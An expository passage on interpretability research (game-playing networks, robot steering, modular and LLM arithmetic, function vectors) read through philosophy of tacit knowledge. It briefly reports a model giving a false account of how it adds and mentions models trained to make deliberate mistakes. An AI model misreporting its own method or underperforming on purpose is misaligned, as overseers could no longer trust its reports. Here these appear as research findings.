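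Taufeeque and colleagues used the rule to improve the network's performance. They had studied the network on the 10 × 10 boards it was trained on. On a 40 × 40 level, long routes faded before the network completed them. When the researchers multiplied the copying kernels by 1.4, the routes remained stable and the network solved the level.

Because the same kernel acts at every square, one mechanism handles pushes to the right anywhere on the board. This is close to what Davies's condition of causal systematicity requires for tacit knowledge of a rule. The network's designers built in the sharing, but training determined what the kernels do. The Othello transformer has no such sharing between squares, so it would have to learn the same pattern separately for different squares, which makes it less surprising to find a collection of local rules there.

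### A preference that the plan does not contain

Training penalised the Sokoban network for every move, so it learnt to prefer short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plan channels do not encode each route's length or total penalty. Routes grow a few squares at a time, so a shorter one usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the others. The researchers used this mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

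A probe for route length could still succeed by counting the active squares in a finished plan, and the network probably does something similar when it estimates its future reward. But the network's tendency to choose short routes comes from how fast the kernels extend them, not from this count. Similarly, Dennett's chess program brought its queen out early without having a rule for doing so.

Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered. They also found the main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately. For Sokoban, researchers have found both intermediate quantities and a substantial part of the transformation rule. The network has only one task, so again nobody needed to look for task identity.

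### Are the plans instructions?

Under Ward's criterion, a directive representation can reach one outcome through different behaviours. The plan feature "push the box right from this square" is an example. To carry it out, the player must first reach the square to the left of the box, which takes two steps up from one starting point and a walk round a wall from another. The feature's contribution is also specific, as Ward requires, because replacing "right" with "down" at the box's square changes the direction of the push.

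The feature therefore appears to meet the criterion. A direct test would keep the edit the same, change only the player's starting position, and check whether the player pushes the box in the same direction each time.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found eight channels for the player's immediate next move. Changing these channels made the network take a different move in about 99% of cases. Each channel always produces the same move, so the network's plans seem to end in features that trigger specific moves. The features for the player's route are harder to classify. The player can follow "enter this square from the left" by many routes from far away, but in only one way when standing next to the square.

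The plan features may have descriptive content too. "The next box on this square will go right" is a prediction that the rest of the game will show to be true or false. Bush and colleagues trained their probe on labels of this kind, so its accuracy doesn't show whether a feature is an instruction or a forecast. Evidence that it is an instruction came from editing the network's state, which changed its behaviour to match.

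### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network is a transformer that treats each board square as a token. On positions where the network finds a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

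Their interventions suggest that the network also uses this information. Changing the activations on squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of the next move. They also found attention steps that pass information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. These are some of the connections a look-ahead procedure would need, but they don't show the full rule for choosing between continuations.

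*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep. The network also seemed to evaluate several lines of play, not just the best one. Both results varied greatly with the position, so a probe trained on positions that favour look-ahead could misrepresent how the network usually selects moves.

Even when look-ahead works, it may not decide the move. Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that the network solves correctly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated their tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed or had worked but been overridden. It concludes that preferences learnt in training override look-ahead. In such a position, a probe could detect a good future move that the network does not play. Mallen and colleagues found a similar gap between activations and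 output in language models they trained to make mistakes. Chess researchers have found intermediate quantities and part of the mechanism that connects them, but a network can have both and still make the wrong move.

### Robots

The moves in these games are symbols on a grid, but Ryle and his critics also discussed skilled movement, such as swimming. The closest artificial case is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to pick up a cup, and outputs movements for a robot.

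Much of the research so far concerns *steering*, changing a model's activations to alter what the robot does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) credits Häon and colleagues with introducing steering for these models in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025). Also in 2025, Molinari and colleagues probed for models of the world that might emerge during training, and Khan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable directions for steering a model called Magma.

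Later papers use similar tools. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) ties sparse autoencoder features to events. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses multi-dimensional features instead of single directions to control robots more finely.

A feature that is active whenever a robot grasps something might describe the camera image rather than encode an instruction to grasp, because the image shows the gripper close to an object each time. Steering can rule this out if adding the feature makes the robot grasp when it otherwise would not. Even then, the feature might only trigger a fixed movement of the arm.

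Researchers could distinguish a directive representation from a trigger by adding the same feature while varying the object's shape, the object's position and the arm's starting point. A directive representation would still produce a grasp, as in Ward's example of the monkey, while a trigger would make the arm repeat one movement and miss whenever the object was somewhere else.

Unlike the game networks, robot models carry out many tasks, so a feature that steers a robot could represent either the current task, such as stacking rather than pouring, or an intermediate quantity, such as where the gripper should go next. To distinguish between these, researchers could give the robot a new task that requires the same next movement and see whether the feature stays the same. Neither steering nor this test would reveal the rule the model uses to turn images into joint movements.

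## Addition by different procedures

Addition is a good test of whether a probe can tell procedures apart, because several procedures for adding give the same answers. People also learn at school to write out a rule for addition, while nobody can write down the full rule for a skill like grasping a cup. Researchers who study a network that adds can therefore compare what they find with procedures they already know.

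### Adding on a circle

The best-understood case is *modular addition*, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add in this way with 113 numbers instead of 12. They trained their main network, which had one layer, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call *grokking*.

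A person would probably add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network represents each number as an angle instead. On the 12-hour clock, every hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. This procedure never checks whether the total has passed 12, so a probe for the result of that check would target something the procedure doesn't need.

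The network represents a number *a* by the coordinates of a point on the circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is the angle for one unit (30° on the clock). It combines two points using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

For 8 and 6 the points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) lies at 60°, so the answer is 2.

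In the last step, the network gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right one. For 8 + 6, the answer 2 scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, which leaves too small a margin. The network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers lie 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places apart. If all five circles count equally, the right answer's scores total 5 and those of the number next to it total about −2.

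Nanda and colleagues read much of this procedure from the weights. The weights that convert the last neurons' activity into scores matched sines and cosines at the five frequencies with an error below 0.55%. Along the matching directions, the sines and cosines of *a* + *b* accounted for at least 93% of the variation in the neurons' activity. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. Here researchers found both the intermediate quantities and the transformation rule. The pattern seems to be robust, since *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports it in every training run, with each neuron specialising in one frequency.

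Finding the procedure depended on looking for the right quantities, as it did for the Othello network. Networks that multiply in modular arithmetic had seemed to use every frequency at once, which made them look much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they seemed to do so because the analysis arranged the numbers in their usual order. The numbers can also be written as powers of a single number and ordered by exponent. In arithmetic modulo 7, for example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 7, 3³ leaves 6 and 3⁵ leaves 5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 12. Ordering the numbers by exponent shows that the network uses only a few frequencies and multiplies by adding exponents.

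### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the procedure above the *Clock* and reported that a small change to the network leads it to use a different procedure. They trained two networks to add with 59 numbers, and both learnt to answer every problem correctly. The first was a standard one-layer transformer, which they concluded uses the Clock. In the second, they fixed the attention step so that it always gave both inputs equal weight.

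The Clock multiplies the two inputs' coordinates, which fixed attention cannot do. Fixed attention averages them instead, which gives the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the *Pizza*, because the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. The table shows where each procedure puts four pairs that add to 2 on the 12-hour clock.

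| Sum | Clock: angle and distance from centre | Pizza: angle and distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 60°, 1 | 30°, 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 60°, 1 | 210°, 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 60°, 1 | 30°, 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 60°, 1 | no angle, 0 |

To get from the midpoint to the answer, the Pizza has to double the angle, since 30° and 210° both double to 60°. It can do this approximately by dropping minus signs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* for any angle *t*. Dropping a minus sign is easy for a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero.

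The last row shows the Pizza's weakness. The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the clock, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, though their sum is 4 rather than 2. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause more errors. Using several circles largely solves this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

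Both procedures usually give the right answer the highest score, but their scores differ:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It makes the Pizza's score for the right answer depend on how far apart the two inputs are.

Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the networks apart. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's score varies among equally distant pairs, as a share of its variation across all pairs. A low value means that distance explains most of the variation. The Pizza network had a value of 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. *Gradient symmetricity* compares a score's response to a small change in the first input's representation with its response to the same change in the second's. The responses should match in a Pizza network because it averages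 the two representations, whereas in a Clock network the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The Pizza network scored 99.37% and the Clock network 33.36%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many more networks, varying how freely attention could operate. Most of those that arranged numbers in circles resembled one procedure or the other, and some may have combined the two. All the one-layer networks reached perfect accuracy, but only about a third of them arranged numbers in circles. The researchers left most of the other networks' solutions unexplained.

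### One procedure or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They trained 703 networks of each design and studied groups of neurons with the same frequency. They also examined a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a disc, the shape that the Pizza's midpoints make. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

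*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports in its summary that networks of several designs share a single approach when described at a more abstract level. Each network splits the problem into smaller ones and combines the results, in a way that approximates the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem gives the conditions under which a number can be recovered from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

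Some difference between the two designs remains. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that neither of the 2023 measures always separates them, but by their own statistics the designs differ strongly in gradient symmetricity and much less in distance irrelevance. They also found that some neurons in the standard transformer respond to a term that the simple Pizza lacks, which they attribute to attention. The two networks could therefore share an overall method but carry out one of its steps differently. Whether that makes one procedure or two depends on how finely one divides procedures, and Ward's criterion has the same problem with behaviours.

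### The argument from identical outputs

Suppose researchers train a truth probe on each of two networks that add correctly by different procedures, using statements such as "8 + 6 = 2" and "8 + 6 = 3". Arithmetic alone determines whether each statement is true, so the labels are the same for both networks. Labels that record whether the network's own answer is right are also the same, because both networks are always right, so neither kind of label distinguishes the two procedures.

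This argument holds even if the Clock and the Pizza are the same procedure. Nanda and colleagues trained a network that had memorised the answers to its training pairs at an early stage and calculated them on circles by the end. It answered those pairs correctly at both stages, so their labels are the same.

The argument is only about labels, but a probe also depends on activations. Take the label "the sum is 2" and idealised versions of the two procedures on the 12-hour clock. After the Clock combines its inputs, every pair that makes 2 is at 60°, and a straight line can separate that point from the other eleven, so a linear probe will always be right. In the Pizza, the midpoint for 1 + 1 is at 30° and the midpoint for 7 + 7 is directly opposite, at 210°. Any straight boundary with both midpoints on the same side must also have the centre on that side, and the centre is the midpoint for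 11 + 5, which makes 4. A linear probe on the midpoints must therefore make mistakes, even though the labels are the same and each network can still give the right answer.

A researcher who didn't know about the Pizza procedure could easily misread this result as evidence that the network had not yet combined the two numbers. The probe's failure is evidence for the Pizza only after someone works out where the Pizza would put each point. Similarly, truth probes for two networks could have different directions because the networks use different procedures, or merely because their training started from different random weights.

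Probes for intermediate quantities give more specific evidence. In the idealised Pizza, the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two inputs are. In the idealised Clock, every combined point is the same distance from the centre, so this information is lost. A nonlinear probe that can measure distance from the centre would therefore be better at recovering how far apart the inputs are from the Pizza than from the Clock. However, a real network might keep a copy of the original inputs elsewhere in the same activation, and the probe could use that copy instead.

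An intervention would avoid this problem. Researchers could reverse the signs of both coordinates, which moves the point for 8 + 6 to the opposite side of the centre. The Pizza would still output 2, because it gives the same result for opposite points. The Clock's point would move from 60° to 240°, so its output would change to 8.

### Three accounts of arithmetic in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers have described what they learn in three main ways.

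Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics" to do arithmetic. They studied four models and focused on Llama3-8B, which represents every number up to 1,000 as one token and so has no separate digits to carry between. A linear probe could recover the answer to a problem such as 226 − 68 only at the final token, from layer 16 onwards. They therefore examined the neurons in the later layers and found that about 200 per layer were enough to explain most of the model's performance.

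Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even input. No single pattern determines the answer, but a range and a last digit together can leave very few candidates. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems.

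The researchers chose the patterns by looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that this could impose human categories on the model. They also tested why some answers were wrong, and found that the relevant neurons gave the right number slightly less support, not that there were too few of them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a procedure much closer to the Clock. In three medium-sized language models, numbers lie on a generalised *helix*, a spiral that rises as it turns. A number's height gives its size, and its position around each turn gives its remainder, such as its last digit. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix of the sum, and they report interventions that support this.

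A third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. In the model, one path roughly estimates the total, while another, running in parallel, uses what amounts to a lookup table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

These accounts overlap. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 implements a rule of thumb, but its activity also repeats every ten numbers, like a position on a circle. A rough estimate of the sum's size could come from a range heuristic or from the height of the helix. The accounts differ mainly in whether they treat such neurons as separate rules or as parts of one calculation, and a probe for the last digit would succeed in either case.

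Models may also handle carries in a way that none of these accounts describes. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models often look only one digit ahead. This is a problem when a model writes a sum from left to right. For 345 + 155, the first digit depends on whether the tens carry. The tens add up to 9, so they carry only if the units do. A model that looks only at the tens cannot tell whether to write 4 or 5. Baeumel and colleagues found that this shortcut works fairly well for adding two numbers but fails for more, where carrying is more complicated.

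### Counting months with ordinary addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how heuristics and trigonometry are related. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, but the model does not answer by moving six places round it, which would resemble the method of the modular addition networks.

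The researchers first looked for the directions in the activations that carry each month, then copied only those directions between prompts. When they did this just before a processing step in layer 18, the answer changed as predicted more than 95% of the time. Immediately after that step, the rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the model had already combined the month with the number. A probe could read the circle of months at the word "August" in many layers, but it could not reliably read a circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25. Although the circle of months was easy to decode, the model did not seem to use it for the addition.

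They confirmed this by copying the result for "six months after August" into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60% of these tests, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. The extra 100 is a clue to the procedure, because Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents sums on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. Since 100 is a multiple of all six, 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

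Goodfire, an AI company involved in the study, works through 6 + 8 in its account, *a geometric calculator*. The circle for 2 gives a remainder of 0, and those for 5 and 10 both give 4. The sum could therefore be 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the larger circles narrow it to 14.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for them on addition problems, then used the probes' directions to change the model's answers about months. For "four months after March", changing the internal sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such edits generally worked. But the edits had to be very strong, which suggests that other features also influence the answer.

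They traced the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that step. Switching these off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the same step reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each circle. Every neuron in a group pushes the result in some direction on the circle, and the pushes add up to the position of the correct remainder.

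This favours the trigonometric account for the main step of addition in this model. Neurons that look like separate heuristics when examined one at a time work together on the same circle. But Feucht and colleagues studied only addition, in one model, and did not determine how the model converts 14 to February. Nikankin and colleagues examined neurons across sixteen layers and four operations, so many of the heuristics they found may belong to later steps that turn a sum into a written answer. Neither study shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds.

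A probe that identifies the task may not identify the procedure the model uses. It could learn to distinguish questions about months from questions about hours because the wording differs, even though the model uses the same neurons to add in both. Tasks with different labels can therefore share a procedure, just as statements with the same truth label can involve different procedures. Different operations can also share components. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) reports that in models trained on both addition and subtraction, some of the addition mechanism also drives subtraction.

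### What a model reports about its method

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explains how it added 36 and 59, it describes the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the one and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model used the parallel paths instead. Its explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but it is a false description of what the model did.

The model could produce this explanation without intending to deceive. Its training text contains many explanations of the school method, but nobody had written down the method its weights carry out. The model could therefore have learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. One example is not enough to establish how often this happens, though language models show other gaps between stating a rule and applying it.

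Such a mismatch could mislead a researcher who used a truth probe to find out how the model adds. The statement "To add 36 and 59, carry the one" describes a reasonable way to get the answer, so a probe might correctly score it as true. The statement "You carried the one when you added 36 and 59" is about the model, and the probe might score that as true as well if the model represents its own method the way it describes it. Neither score would be evidence that the model carries the one when it adds.

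A probe for the carry could also succeed during the sum itself even if the model does no carrying, since the digits 6 and 9 already determine the carry. To test for a separate carrying step, researchers would have to change the carry while leaving the two digits alone, and see whether the answer dropped from 95 to 85.

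## Vectors that make a language model perform a task

Unlike a network that only plays Othello, a language model has to keep track of which task it is doing, because the same weights translate, add and find opposites. If a prompt reads "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a capable model continues with "light", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Researchers call this *in-context learning* because the model learns the task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Whatever makes the model treat this prompt differently from one about translation must therefore be in its activations. In 2023 two groups independently found that they could take a vector from one run and use it to make the model perform the same task in another.

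### Extracting a function vector

Attention, the step that passes information between tokens, consists of several *heads* that work in parallel. Each head adds its own output, a list of numbers, to the activation of the token the model is processing. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry information about the task. Their method has six steps:

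1. Run the model on prompts that contain examples of a task *t*, and keep the prompts it answers correctly. For each head *a*, average its output at the last token. Call this average *ā*ₜ.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "night", and record the probability the model now gives to the right answer.
3. Repeat the run with one head's output replaced by *ā*ₜ, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
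4. Average this rise over many prompts and tasks, and select the heads with the highest averages.
5. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for the task. The sum is the function vector.
6. Add this vector to the last token's activation in a new run, about a third of the way through the layers.

In symbols, the effect in step 3 and the vector in step 5 are

effect(*a*) = P(right answer, with *a* set to *ā*ₜ) − P(right answer, with *a* unchanged)

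*v*ₜ = Σ *ā*ₜ, summed over the selected heads.

If the model gave "light" a probability of 0.10 after a shuffled prompt and 0.16 when one head's output was replaced, that head's effect would be 0.06. The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ between tasks. Todd and colleagues used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and 100 of the 5,120 heads in the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion.

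They built vectors for more than 40 simple tasks. The table gives average accuracy on six of them: opposites, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. The averages include only questions that each model answers correctly after ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
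| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Averaging the whole activation at one layer, instead of selecting heads, raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples to only 9.5%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of *x*, I usually", with a word in place of *x*, GPT-J continued with the word's opposite 61.1% of the time with the antonym vector and never without it.

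Some function vectors, such as the one for opposites, must contain more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector for capital cities into words, the most probable were "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". They then built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 top words as the originals. With the substitutes, accuracy on capital cities fell from 83.2% to 58.1%, so the list accounts for much of that vector's effect, but accuracy on opposites fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

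### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the whole activation at the final arrow of a prompt. If the prompt ended "corn →", that activation might already contain the answer, "yellow". They therefore ended the examples with an unrelated word, such as "plum", and stored the arrow's activation at a middle layer. They then ran the model on "corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation with the stored one. The stored vector contains nothing about corn, and the new run contains no examples. If *S* is the set of examples and *x* is the question, the model's normal output *T*(*S*, *x*) should then be close to

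*f*(*x*; θ(*S*)),

where θ(*S*) is the task vector and *f* is the rest of the model's computation.

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks on models with up to 30 billion weights. With the vector in place of examples, the models kept on average about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10% to 20% without the vector. They also tested vectors that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to choose the last item of a list and the vector came from the task of choosing the first, the model gave the first item in 78% of cases.

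For each task, the researchers made 50 vectors from different examples and different unrelated words. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, so a probe for task identity would probably do well. But it could do well just because prompts for the same task share vocabulary, such as French words. The transplants are stronger evidence because they changed which task the model performed.

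### Which heads learn from examples

An earlier explanation of in-context learning was based on *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared in a text, such a head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". This copying would not produce a word's opposite unless the prompt had already paired the two words.

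Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. However, heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other, so removing induction heads could also remove some of the function vector mechanism.

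Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function vector heads by removing the leading heads of one kind while keeping those of the other. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, whereas removing function vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, removing either kind had about the same effect.

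Part of the disagreement with earlier work came from how learning was measured. Earlier researchers compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training and found that many function vector heads began as induction heads, but no function vector heads became induction heads. They speculate that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism.

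*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) divides the selected heads into "writers", which make the correct answer more likely, and "cancellers", which make it less likely. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. A head that cancels in one task can help in another. A probe might therefore decode the task from a head that makes the model worse at it.

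Researchers also disagree about where to find task vectors and how to extract them. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies a set of heads that produce task representations in a version of Llama 3.1, and most of them are not among the top 20 function vector heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how much their average output on a task differs from their output on general text, without testing the effect of replacing each one. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate vector from each prompt because an average over many prompts can hide differences between them.

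### Being told and being shown

A prompt can also state the task without examples, as in "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from such instructions and compared them with vectors from examples. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they replaced it with random tokens, unrelated text or an instruction for another task. They used about 50 sets of questions and several models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

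The instruction vectors worked, raising accuracy in the best models from below 20% to above 50% on questions without examples or instructions. But they came mostly from different attention heads than the example vectors did. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The effect of instructions was also spread more evenly over many heads.

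Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit comes from making a stronger change. Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, choosing heads with one kind of prompt (instructions or examples) and recording their outputs on the other. Choosing heads with instructions and recording their outputs on examples mostly worked better than the reverse. A stronger change does not easily explain this difference, and the two mixtures should have worked about equally well if both kinds of prompt used the same mechanism.

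Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples activate partly overlapping mechanisms, but say they cannot rule out a common representation that their method missed. Even if one exists, a probe trained on prompts with examples to detect translation could miss the task when a user simply asks for a translation.

The comparison between instructions and examples resembles the difference between being told how to do something and being shown how, but it is narrower. The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" specifies the task but gives no method, unlike the maxims that Ryle's chess player memorised. The examples don't teach the model any capitals beyond the few they contain. Both kinds of prompt direct the model to something it can already do, so the experiment compares two ways of specifying the task, and the model could be using the same skill in both cases.

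Researchers could check this by following the two vectors into the later layers. For addition, they could switch off the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in Llama-3.1-8B. If the instruction vector and the example vector both stopped working, the model would be using one procedure that either vector could trigger.

### Tasks that need more than one vector

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed if the model's accuracy with the vector is close to its accuracy with examples and higher than its accuracy without them. Some vectors from the original experiments fail this test. In the smallest model that Hendel and colleagues used, accuracy on English to Spanish translation fell from 76% with examples to 26% with the vector. Todd and colleagues found similar gaps for tasks that combine two steps. GPT-J pluralized the last word in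 a list with 90% accuracy after ten examples, but with 28% accuracy when it had the function vector instead.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, predicted a class of tasks for which one vector should fail. They conjecture that a task vector works like a single example, made by blending the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, one example with input *p* and output *q* makes the model answer a question *x* with

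*Wx* = *q*(*p*·*x*),

where *p*·*x* is a single number. Every answer is then a multiple of *q*.

A two-way task, such as switching the case of a letter ("a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b"), requires *Wx* = *y* and *Wy* = *x* for each pair *x* and *y*. Both *x* and *y* must then be multiples of *q*, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* twice multiplies *x* by *c*² and has to give *x* back, so *c* is 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks that should work are therefore copying, where *y* = *x*, and opposites, which Dong and colleagues treat as *y* = −*x*.

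Their results for Llama-7B, an older model with 7 billion weights, largely fit the prediction:

| Task | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with one vector |
|---|---|---|
| Small letter to capital | 100% | 91% |
| Capital to small letter | 100% | 99% |
| Switch between small and capital | 100% | 55% |
| Switch between singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| Give the opposite | 83% | 73% |
| Copy | 100% | 98% |

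When the task was to switch a letter's case, the model with the vector produced the right letter but could not select the right case. It made no mistakes when given examples, so the vector had lost something that the examples supplied. The evidence is weaker for switching between English and French, because the model reached only 54% even with examples, compared with 35% with the vector.

The mathematical argument cannot be the full explanation. If every answer really were a multiple of *q*, one vector could not turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals either, but in practice it does this well. The later layers of a real model do much more than the simplified model allows. The two-way tasks still show that a vector can carry part of a task and leave out the part that makes the response depend on the input.

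### A feature that is neither true nor false

The antonym vector has no obvious truth value. "Light is the opposite of dark" is true, but finding an opposite is a task that a model can succeed or fail at. Researchers can still distinguish such vectors by task, and adding one changes what the model does. If the vector represents a task to carry out, probes and interventions also work on features that are neither true nor false.

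A probe for the vector may use a true-or-false label, such as "this prompt sets the antonym task", but that label is the researcher's description and doesn't make the vector itself true or false. Similarly, a stop sign is an instruction, even though the sentence "this sign tells drivers to stop" is true or false.

Dong and colleagues' conjecture raises a more difficult objection. If a task vector works like a blended example, its content might be descriptive, such as "the words in this prompt are paired as opposites". That description would be true of the prompt the vector came from but false of the prompt it is added to. The model would then produce an opposite because it continues whatever pattern it represents the prompt as having. The vector could also be a pushmi-pullyu representation, which both describes the pattern and directs the model to continue it.

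One could test this by inserting the vector among examples of a different task, then asking the model either to continue the pattern or to name it. The vector would look like an instruction if it changed only the continuations, but if the model also named the wrong pattern, the vector would describe a task as well. Even then, it would influence how the model carried out the task in addition to reporting a fact.

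### What the vector leaves to the weights

A function vector could make a model translate without containing any of the translation procedure. Todd and colleagues take this view, comparing the vector to a function reference in programming, which lets a program call a stored function without copying its instructions. Adding a vector in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that the vector relies on later layers to carry out the task. The main accuracy figures count only questions that the model could already answer from examples, so they are not evidence that a vector can supply an ability the model lacks.

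Davidson and colleagues found something similar when they moved instruction vectors into *base models*, which are trained only to predict text, from versions trained further to follow instructions. The vectors greatly improved the accuracy of three base models, in some cases almost to the level of the further-trained versions. The base models' weights must already have been sufficient to perform the tasks, at least once a vector had selected the task.

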